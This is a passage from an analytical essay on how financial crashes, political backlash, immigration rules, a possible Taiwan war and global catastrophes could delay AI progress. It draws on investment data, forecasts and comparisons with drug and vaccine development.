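TSMC's factories kept running through the Gulf war, but AI also depends on continued spending on chips, permission to build and operate, and engineers who are free to move to where the work is. A recession, an election or a change in visa rules could cut off any of these, even if no equipment were damaged.

### How much of the boom runs on borrowed money

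*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the year's total for five large technology companies at up to $828 billion.

The four companies raised their spending plans during the war, even though it closed a major oil route. In January, a month before the first attack on Iran, they expected to spend at least $640 billion, and by July at least $720 billion. Some of the increase probably reflects higher prices, especially for memory, so it overstates the growth in computing power. The European Central Bank (2026) credits optimism about AI with supporting investment and growth through this year's energy, trade and weather shocks in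 its *Financial Stability Review*.

More of the money now comes from lenders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the year's investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a lower market estimate, which uses a different definition.

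Both totals include debt from data-center developers and other firms. EconoTimes puts bond sales by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $228 billion to $296 billion. If these are the same five companies that plan to spend up to $828 billion, they are borrowing roughly a third of that amount and paying for the rest mostly with money from their own businesses.

Some of these companies could not keep spending at this pace without loans or savings. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter to September, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Amazon would have had to cut that spending by 45% to cover it from operations alone. Oracle, which took in $23.1 billion and spent $28.5 billion, would have had to cut by 19%.

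The companies have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. Lichtenberg lists over $1 trillion in leases that have not started yet, and over $2 trillion in guarantees and in contracts that require payment even if the buyer doesn't use what it ordered. These commitments would keep construction going through a short recession, because the companies could not easily cancel them, but would add to the losses in a long one.

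Fears about AI spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, at the end of October. Yet by Moltzen's count, four companies raised $50 billion plus €15 billion for data centers between 29 October and 5 November. Companies could still sell bonds after a bad week for shares, though a banking crisis might prevent that.

### What the crashes of 2000 and 2008 did to chips

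Both crashes hit chipmakers hard. The Nasdaq Composite index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the chip industry's own statistics show how far sales and investment fell with it:

| | Crash of 2000 | Crash of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | $204 billion in 2000, $139 billion in 2001 | $256 billion in 2007, $226 billion in 2009 |
| Fall in chip sales | 32% | 11% |
| Sales of chipmaking equipment | $48 billion in 2000, about $20 billion in 2002 | $43 billion in 2007, $16 billion in 2009 |
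| Fall in equipment sales | Nearly 60% | 63% |
| Chip sales passed the old peak | 2004 | 2010 |

Sales of chipmaking equipment fell much further than chip sales because chipmakers with idle machines had no reason to buy new ones. Equipment sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2017.

Technical progress suffered far less than investment. Intel, then the leader in chip manufacturing, introduced its 45-nanometre process in late 2007 and its 32- and 22-nanometre processes in early 2010 and 2012, close to its usual two-year schedule. In February 2009, near the bottom of the recession, it announced a $7 billion investment in American factories. TSMC also spent more on new capacity in 2009 than in 2008.

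Nordhaus's growth rates each cover about a decade, so they could hide a bad year or two. The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, is better for detecting a short delay. The combined speed of the 500 machines grew 12.6-fold between June 2000 and June 2004, or by nearly 90% a year, with no sign of the first crash. The second crash is easier to see, as annual growth fell from 93% in the year to June 2009 to 43% in the year to June 2010, then recovered to 82% and 110% over the next two years.

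The supercomputers' combined speed grew 14.4-fold between June 2004 and June 2008, and 10.5-fold over the next four years. If the earlier pace was normal, the machines of 2012 were five or six months behind. That estimate may be too high, because growth could have slowed anyway as chips became harder to improve. It may also be too low as a guide to AI, because governments pay for many supercomputers and do not need to show investors a profit.

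### What a crash would do to AI now

The Federal Reserve compares the data-center boom with the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies, many of them young and unprofitable, laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Telecom's share of risky, high-yield American bonds rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half in 2000. After the crash, most of the fibre lay unused.

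The biggest spenders on AI are among the most profitable companies in the world, and their chips are in heavy use. But weaker firms now owe more of the debt. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, cites an estimate that companies building their first data center account for almost half of planned American capacity. Lenders are already becoming more selective, and if they tighten further, these first-time developers would probably lose credit first.

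Debt also makes a crash worse for everyone else. According to Asia Times (2025), the economists Jordà, Schularick and Taylor found that bubbles are most dangerous when credit has grown along with asset prices. When only shares collapse, as mostly happened in 2000, investors end up poorer but can carry on. If borrowers default, banks and insurers may stop lending even to healthy companies.

Chips also age faster than fibre. An accelerator lasts perhaps five years, while a cable that nobody needed in 2001 was still useful ten years later. But if a crash bankrupted some chip owners, the surviving labs could buy or rent those chips cheaply.

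Suppose that AI companies bought a third less computing power than in the year before a crash, about the fall in world chip sales in 2001, and that purchases stayed at that level. With the growth rates used earlier, AI would fall behind by these amounts:

| Length of the slump | Delay if algorithms keep improving | Delay if algorithms depend entirely on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 months | 7.6 months |
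| 2 years | 5.5 months | 16 months |
| 3 years | 8.7 months | 26 months |

These delays are much longer than those from an earthquake or a flood, mainly because a slump lasts longer. The estimates are probably somewhat too high, because computing power gets cheaper over time, so a third less money would buy more than two thirds of the computing power. The calculation also assumes that supply would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold every year for three years, which investors might not have funded even in good times.

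A crash counts as a disruption here only if its cause lies outside AI. Lichtenberg reports that 87% of the 23 financial industry contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed in the autumn named AI as a risk to the financial system. One fear is that AI will earn less than investors expect, which would be a failure of AI itself. A rise in interest rates caused by a war or government debt would count as a disruption, though it would affect the same loans.

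### Opinion polls

In a poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The other 28% gave neither answer. Majorities of both parties said too fast. The poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, is by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC normally draws its samples from a panel of households recruited at random, which makes its polls more reliable than polls of volunteers.

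Our World in Data, a research and statistics website, compared five surveys because the wording of a question can shift the answers by many points. The title of the comparison, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), states the result. The comparison includes a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though that figure combines those who were "somewhat" concerned with those who were "very" concerned.

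None of these poll questions measures what people would give up to slow AI down. Someone can think AI is moving too fast but still use a chatbot every day and choose a candidate based on the price of petrol. The polls are stronger evidence that politicians could restrict AI without losing votes than that voters will demand restrictions.

### Projects, a lawsuit and three bills

Opposition has had its clearest effect near the building sites. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. Legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of a ban. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026),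 but that was still more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch had begun to track in that period. Data Center Watch also found 843 opposition groups in 49 states.

These totals are a poor measure of lost computing power. They count a project that won its permit two months late alongside one that the developer abandoned, and the dollar values cover buildings and equipment that a company might have installed over several years. A developer blocked in one county can also try another. Data Center Watch gains from interest in the subject, because it sells detailed reports and belongs to 10a Labs, a company that sells research on AI.

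Other records show delays without a clear cause. Bryant cites the market research firm Currence, which found that half of the large data centers announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. Problems with equipment, workers, permits and grid connections were holding projects up, as were angry neighbours. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its investment plan in October by $5 billion, or about 3%, because other companies were late providing data-center capacity, but does not say why they were late.

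If opposition kept a tenth of a year's new AI chips out of service, the delay would be about eight days by the formula used earlier. A delay of months would require a moratorium in several large states or a national one. Even then, companies could build abroad, though they would need to secure new land, permits and power.

The lawsuit and the bills target AI development itself. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. The suit has not slowed development so far, but a court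 order against these five companies could slow AI more than any storm on record.

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, and none had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes how they differ:

| Proposal | Main effect on AI companies | Likely effect on pace |
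|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Slower use; research could continue inside the labs |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could be large, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

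The last column is an inference from the terms of each proposal. Requiring approval before release could still slow research indirectly, because a lab that cannot sell its newest model has less money to develop the next one.

### Backlash and state support

Protests against data centers, unlike a drought in Taiwan, are related to how capable AI is. Most of this opposition would exist even in a peaceful world with a healthy economy, and it is likely to grow as AI grows. It is therefore a reason to expect slower AI progress in general, but only partly a reason to think AI is sensitive to outside events.

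But the two can combine. A war that raises electricity prices makes people angrier about a data center that would use as much power as a city. A recession would make layoffs more frightening, and voters might blame AI for jobs that disappeared for other reasons. Politicians under pressure to respond to either problem would find it much easier to impose a moratorium than to negotiate peace in the Gulf.

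Political conflict can also help the industry. In August 2022, after the pandemic chip shortage and amid growing rivalry with China, the United States passed the CHIPS Act, which set aside $39 billion for chip factories. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion of it for its Arizona factories. Carpinelli and colleagues note that these incentives helped some American plants begin production. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, and his administration presented AI as a race that America had to win.

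Government funding takes effect slowly, though. A grant announced after a crisis pays for a factory that opens years later, while a county can refuse a permit in one evening. Federal agencies also have little say over local zoning, so local governments can hold up AI projects that the federal government strongly supports.

### Engineers who must be free to move

AI research in the United States depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo used papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, to trace where leading researchers had studied. Of those working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

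In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. The charge applies to people hired from abroad, but not to foreign students already in the country who switch to the visa. AI labs can easily afford it, since some of their researchers earn millions of dollars a year. It matters more to a university or a small supplier of chipmaking parts.

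If a lab lost a tenth of its research labour and could not replace it, its software would improve 5.6% more slowly, according to the formula Tadepalli uses, in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55. The lab would fall about two weeks further behind for each year the shortage lasted. Losing a quarter of the labour would put it about five weeks behind per year. The formula treats all researchers as equal, so it would understate the loss if the best people left. World progress would slow less if the researchers who left took jobs at labs elsewhere.

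Programmers can often keep working after they move. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year, and that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies.

A chip factory needs skilled workers on site. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the know-how for tuning a production process as highly specialised and hard to replicate, and a new plant has to get it from an existing one. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who could install its machines. It sent technicians from Taiwan, and local building unions objected to their visas until the two sides reached an agreement in December. The fab started volume production in late 2024, earlier than TSMC had expected after the postponement. About half of the site's 2,200 employees that year had come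 from Taiwan.

An immigration raid can stop this kind of work in a day. On 4 September 2025 American immigration officers detained about 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, at a battery factory that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai's chief executive expected a delay of at least two to three months. A similar raid on a chip plant under construction would delay new chip supply, but existing factories would keep producing.

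Training is the longer-term problem. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, expected the industry to add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and warned that 67,000 of them could stay empty. The group lobbies for more visas and training money, so it has a reason to overstate the gap. Data centers compete for some of the same workers, and Bryant reports salaries of $750,000 for top electricians. High pay will draw electricians from other building work within months, but engineers need years to learn to run a leading-edge process.

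Losing skilled workers can set research back for decades. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing a tenth of the scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of the buildings. The bombed departments recovered after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. Most of the dismissed scientists continued working abroad, so German science lost more than science as a whole. Chip engineers would find it harder to continue their work elsewhere, because few places have a leading-edge fab.

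## Forecasts of larger shocks, above all a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could stop its best fabs for years, whereas no natural disaster has stopped them for longer than about ten days. No past disruption has removed the main maker of leading-edge chips, so the only evidence about such a loss comes from forecasts. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that there would generally be no good options if Taiwan came under Chinese control, peacefully or by force, before other countries had invested in their own fabs. Forecasters disagree widely about how long the resulting chip shortage would last.

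### From 20 months to 15 years

The shortest estimate of how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC is 20 months. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay about AI forecasting, cites a report for this figure but doesn't explain the reasoning behind it. "Catching up" could mean making chips as good as TSMC's or making as many of them. A rival could match TSMC's quality on a single production line and still be years away from matching its output.

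Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, gave the longest estimate. In 2022 he predicted that if a war or embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. He thought that replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, and that the lost engineering knowledge would take longer to recover than the factories. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association told him that new fabs elsewhere would take at least a few years and might then produce too many faulty chips. Breckenfeld expected the rest of the world to be at least a decade behind without Taiwan's engineers.

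Schneider's figure implies a larger loss than Taiwan's own output. World chip sales were about $574 billion in 2022, so a return to the levels of 2000 and 2001 would mean losing between two thirds and three quarters of sales. Schneider said TSMC made a little over half of the world's chips, so the rest of the loss would have to come from other countries. He argued that Samsung and Intel could not keep producing without materials from Taiwan. Chipmakers have since replaced much of their neon and helium supplies within months, which makes such a long stoppage less likely, although a specialised chemical is harder to replace than a gas.

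Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected something in between. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They thought production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan, but that this would take years because those fabs would have no free capacity and engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a different manufacturing process. AI companies would also have to outbid Apple for capacity.

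### What a war would destroy

Most of the gap between these estimates comes from different assumptions about which machines, people and factories would survive.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list about a dozen ways TSMC's output could stop or be diverted. Stray missiles could hit the fabs, and Taiwan, China or the United States could sabotage them. The fabs could also run out of gases and spare parts, or foreign suppliers could disable the software in their machines. Even after a peaceful takeover, China might keep the chips for itself. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, argues that China could destroy TSMC with missiles without invading.

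Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would destroy its own fabs to keep them from China, because the threat would probably not deter an invasion and carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's economy and give the United States less reason to help. They find sabotage more believable as a last resort. One target would be the photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns.

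A war over Taiwan would harm AI much more if it destroyed the fabs than if a blockade left them intact, since intact fabs could restart when fuel and materials arrived. After such destruction, a company that had kept copies of its designs could have new photomasks made in another country, but only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet printing machines. According to Yadav and Reason, TSMC has half of all ASML's machines. ASML has sold roughly 300 of the extreme-ultraviolet type and makes around 50 a year, so replacing half of them would take about three years of its entire output.

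Engineers may be even harder to replace than machines. Yadav and Reason think an organised evacuation of them is unlikely, because it would require identifying the irreplaceable people, who would also have to be willing to return if needed. But some of their expertise is already abroad, with the Taiwanese staff at TSMC's Arizona site.

Schneider's forecast of 15 years now looks too long, because he made it before TSMC's first Arizona fab was working and production abroad has since grown. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that TSMC's new overseas fabs now produce chips in high volume. TechSpot reports that TSMC has agreed to add four more Arizona plants by 2028 and that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two in Texas. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chipmaking and AI, according to the Stimson Center's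 *All-In on AI*.

Twenty months seems too short to restore the lost output if a war destroys the fabs, because TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona plant to volume production. Three to five years seems more plausible. Twenty months is more believable if the war spares most of the machines, or if several foreign fabs are nearly finished when it starts.

### How far AI would fall behind

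The formula used earlier can turn a loss of chips into a rough delay. Suppose that the yearly supply of new AI chips drops to a fixed share of its pre-war level and stays there, whereas without a war it would have grown 2.5-fold a year:

| Supply that survives | Delay after 20 months | Delay after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 to 20 months | 20 to 60 months |
| A quarter | 6 to 17 months | 18 to 53 months |
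| Half | 5 to 15 months | 16 to 48 months |

The lower figure in each range assumes that algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, and the higher one that they depend entirely on compute.

Keeping half of the prewar chip supply shortens the delay surprisingly little, because the supply of chips for AI normally grows so much every year. Fabs outside Taiwan help much more if they can expand during the war.

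The five-year figures are very uncertain. They assume that chip supply would otherwise have grown almost a hundredfold, though shortages of electricity or money might have prevented that. On the other hand, they don't account for most of today's accelerators wearing out by the end of those five years. A three-month blockade that stopped all new AI chips and then ended cleanly would cause a delay of one to three months.

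Older chips could fill part of the gap. Yadav and Reason think training a leading model on an older generation of chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much. A government at war might pay that, but the same factories would also be making chips for weapons, cars and hospitals.

Some people think a war could speed AI up by bringing in military money, as the Second World War did for computing. Traders on a small play-money prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance of such a speed-up at 18%. The comparison with the 1940s is weak because the builders of early computers could use ordinary parts, while a military AI programme would need the chips that the war had cut off. The state could take accelerators from other users, but this would help its own project more than AI progress in general.

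The effect on which country leads is less clear. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that China's own fabs would survive unless the United States bombed them. But China also gets much of its compute from chips made in Taiwan, and the United States would still have its larger stock of chips and the fabs in Arizona. The United States might therefore keep much of its lead while both countries slowed down.

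### What the economic models add

MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reproduces Bloomberg Economics' January 2024 estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost the world economy $5 trillion and a war $10 trillion, or about 5% and 10% of world output. TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026) reports a newer Bloomberg estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would shrink the world economy by more than 8%. The European Union alone would lose about $2 trillion in the first year. By comparison, world output fell by about 3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

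National losses could be larger. SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, summarises a report in which losing Taiwan's chips cuts American output by 11%, and China's by more. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports that Raymond Greene, the top American representative in Taiwan, said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War. Greene has a diplomatic reason to stress the cost, since he wants to discourage a war.

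These estimates do not translate directly into a delay for AI. Adding the effects of a recession to those of a chip shortage would count some of the damage twice, because losing half its income would not reduce the number of chips a lab could buy if none were for sale. Lack of money would matter more afterwards, when somebody had to pay for new fabs and then buy the chips they made, so a deep recession would mainly lengthen the recovery.

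### How likely a war is

Forecasts of a war cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as yearly risks. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year:

| Forecast | Chance | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, conflict within five years | 14% | 3% |
| Metaculus in May 2023, invasion by 2035 | 40% | 4% |
| About 800 forecasters, invasion within ten years | 37% | 4.5% |
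| McGuire's own estimate, invasion within ten years | 25% | 3% |
| Manifold, invasion before 2030 | 37% | About 11% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote the forecasts in the first two rows. The next two come from *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger's essay on the dangers of an invasion. Manifold is a play-money market cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*.

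Manifold, the outlier, also gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, which the essay's author thought a bit high and bet against. Earlier in the year, traders on Polymarket, who use real money, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2026 at 7%. The best reading of these numbers seems to be a yearly risk of 3% to 4.5%, or between a quarter and a little over a third over ten years. Most of the forecasts are about an invasion, so the risk of any event that cuts off chips, including a blockade, is somewhat higher.

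If there is a 37% chance of losing Taiwan's chips for 20 months, and that loss would delay AI by 7 to 20 months, the expected delay over the decade is about three to seven months. The worst natural disasters on record would delay AI by only days or weeks if they happened today.

### A forecast from 2023 that included disruptions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were unusual in giving wars, pandemics and depressions their own probabilities. They wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research and charities, and estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. By "transformative" they meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They broke this down into ten steps, estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied:

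| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% |

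The product is 0.4%. They estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline, which makes a 30% chance of derailment. They gave natural and engineered pandemics a 5% chance each. They assumed one depression every 200 years, or a 10% chance in 20 years, and thought that half of depressions would cause too long a delay.

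The chance of avoiding all three kinds of disruption is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, which leaves a risk of about 40% that at least one occurs. Yet if no war, pandemic or depression could delay AI, their total would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Most of the pessimism comes from the five technical steps, which together have about a 1% chance of all succeeding.

A critic on the EA Forum objected that the war estimate did not fit the earlier steps. The fifth step already assumes that the world has built huge numbers of chip factories, so production would probably no longer depend on Taiwan, and a war there would be much less likely to derail AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that today's distribution of factories might have influenced them too much. The objection is weaker for the next few years, because AI has succeeded faster than chip production has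 moved out of Taiwan, which will still have most of TSMC's newest capacity in 2028.

The same critic pointed out that unexpected events can also speed AI up, such as a race between states, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, or a flood of investment during an economic boom. Giving each a 5% chance and leaving the other numbers unchanged raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The forecasters agreed that counting such events was reasonable and would give a much higher figure. Any forecast that includes only the surprises that slow AI down is biased low in the same way.

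The technical estimates look much too low for work done on a computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and expected AGI to need a similar number, give or take a factor of 10,000. Using the earlier cost figures for Colossus 2, an H100-equivalent costs about 80 cents an hour to own and run, so $25 buys an hour of about 31 of them, which together perform roughly 3 × 10^16 operations per second. That is 3,000 to 30,000 times less than their figure for the brain. Yet the best public models already have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and one agent normally uses much less hardware than 31 H100s.

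This does not settle the whole forecast, which covered nearly all valuable work, including physical work by robots, and 2043 is still 17 years away. But faster progress also makes their estimates of disruption less relevant. They expected that AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period, which left two decades for something to go wrong. They advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to substantially lower the estimated chances of derailment.

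### Whether AI forecasts still leave out war

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that most AI forecasts consider only a war over AI. But China could invade Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, before its leaders take advanced AI seriously. In one scenario the essay cites, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. According to the essay, the overall forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, don't mention a possible conflict. The essay accepts that a model can leave out such shocks if the forecasters say so and, ideally, estimate how likely the shocks are.

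The argument matters most to people who expect advanced AI in the 2030s. Some *AI 2027* forecasters expect it sooner, which leaves less time for an unrelated war to break out first.

In 2026 some analysts did take an unrelated war into account. Epoch AI assessed the war in Iran and expected even a long conflict to have no great effect on the growth of compute, unless it escalated dramatically. It considered investment from the Gulf states to be at greater risk. But this war had already started, which made it easier to account for than the chance of a future one. A reader commenting on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, an essay written during the Iran war, still asked for a version of the *AI 2027* compute forecast in which the United States loses its supply from Taiwan. The criticism therefore still seems fair for at least some prominent forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

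METR's time horizon kept doubling through the Gulf war and the helium shortage. Extrapolating that trend therefore assumes more disruptions of about that size, but none larger than those of the past few years.

Including the risk of a Taiwan war would probably move most forecasts later by months. Suppose a forecaster expects some level of AI in five years. At the yearly risks in the table above, the chance of an invasion before then is between 14% and 44%. If an invasion would delay AI by 7 to 20 months, the average date becomes one to nine months later. This is a modest correction, since forecasts of advanced AI often differ by many years. It would be much larger with Schneider's estimate of a 15-year delay.

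Forecasters also can't treat AI progress and the risk of war as completely independent. Lawfare discusses how rapid American progress in AI could make Taiwan a target if China's leaders came to see that progress as a threat. A war that began for this reason would be most likely in the scenarios where AI was advancing fastest.

### Nuclear war, severe pandemics and abrupt climate change

A Taiwan war could also become nuclear. McGuire and Ottinger put the chance of a nuclear war over Taiwan at 0.9%, multiplying a 37% chance of invasion, a 50% chance that the United States joins in and a 5% chance that the fighting then becomes nuclear. Using McGuire's own estimate of 25% for an invasion would lower the result to 0.6%. The 5% is a personal judgement, based mainly on the risk of accidents and uncontrolled escalation.

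In a survey cited by McGuire and Ottinger, superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and experts 8%, that nuclear war from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the risk is spread evenly, that is roughly 0.5% to 1% per decade. The bombs could destroy power grids, data centers and fabs. Soot from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, and survivors would need food, fuel and medicine long before they needed accelerators. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia.

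The same survey put the chance of a pandemic that deadly at 2% to 4% by 2100. A less extreme pandemic is much more likely in the near term. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite an estimate of about 1% a year for one like the 1918 influenza, which they say killed about 1% of humanity. Most fabs stayed open during COVID-19, but they might have to close if many more workers were ill or afraid to come in. If every factory that makes AI chips closed for two months and then recovered fully, AI would fall behind by about three weeks, or two months if algorithms depended entirely on new chips. A pandemic that killed many of the engineers could delay AI for years.

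Abrupt climate change is unlikely to stop AI development within the next ten years. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had medium confidence that the Atlantic currents would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

The most extreme of these catastrophes would stop AI development by stopping industry as a whole. Their possibility is a good reason to doubt any forecast that gives AI a nearly certain date, but it is little evidence of how sensitive AI is compared with other technologies, since vaccine factories and power stations would close too.

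## How medicine, energy and other technologies compare

Shocks smaller than a global catastrophe are a better test of whether AI is more sensitive than other technologies, because they have hurt some technologies badly and hardly affected others. The difference depends partly on how few suppliers a technology relies on, how exposed the work is to weather, how long it takes to develop something new, how much public permission it needs, and how strong its buffers are.

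Progress in medicine means new treatments reaching patients. In solar power and batteries it mostly means lower costs, and in farming it means better crop varieties. A shortage of an existing drug or fertiliser can do great harm without slowing any of these kinds of progress.

### Clinical trials during the pandemic

A crisis can disrupt the development of new drugs, although people who expect AI to carry on through one often expect the same of medicine. A new drug has to go through clinical trials, which need patients willing to visit a hospital and staff with time to see them. Both were hard to find in early 2020.

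Audisio, Lia and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Non-COVID-19 Clinical Trials*, studied 161,377 trials on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and compared monthly figures for 2020 with forecasts from a model fitted to 2015 to 2018. In April 2020, researchers started 765 trials, 61% fewer than the 1,976 forecast. New starts were clearly below the forecast from March to June and then recovered. Over the year, researchers started 12% fewer trials than in 2019.

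More trials than expected also stopped early. The gap was largest in November, when 378 stopped compared with a forecast of 256. The number of trials completed did not fall, probably because trials already far along when the pandemic began were more likely to finish.

Estimates of how many trials the pandemic interrupted vary widely. *Impact of coronavirus disease 2019 pandemic on good clinical practice trials* reports 1,052 suspensions in March and April 2020, 905 of them because of the pandemic. That is only about 1% of the roughly 100,000 trials that Audisio and colleagues counted as active during the pandemic. But they also cite a US National Institutes of Health estimate that the pandemic stopped or interrupted almost 80% of trials for other diseases. Much of the gap is probably because the sources count different things. A hospital that enrols nobody for six weeks has interrupted its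 trial, but its researchers may never update the registry, so the registry figure is too low. The 80% estimate doesn't include how long the interruptions lasted.

If researchers cannot see patients for three months, a clinical trial will usually finish about three months late. By the formula used earlier, three months without new AI chips would delay AI by only about one month if algorithms kept improving. Drug development has no comparable source of progress that continues while a trial is paused.

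The pandemic did not obviously reduce the number of new drugs reaching patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 48 new drugs in 2019, 53 in 2020, 50 in 2021 and 37 in 2022. The drop in 2022 could be a delayed effect of the pandemic, but the FDA approved only 22 in 2016, before the pandemic. If 12% fewer trials in one year eventually meant 12% fewer drugs, the loss would be about six drugs spread over several years, too few to notice when approvals vary this much from year to year.

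### Why vaccines came so quickly

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than usual mostly because they spent less time waiting. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped the stages of testing, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Researchers could also build on years of work on related viruses.

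The pandemic itself made the COVID-19 vaccine trials faster, because a trial of this kind can end only when enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer began its main trial, of about 44,000 people, in late July and got its final result in November, after 170 participants had fallen ill with COVID-19. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial might have taken about three years.

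The COVID-19 pandemic slowed most medical research but led to the fastest vaccine development in history. Some of the money and staff for the vaccine came from work on other diseases. Whether a disruption speeds up work on a treatment depends largely on whether the treatment can remedy that disruption, and a cancer drug could not remedy the pandemic.

### Cheap drugs from a few countries

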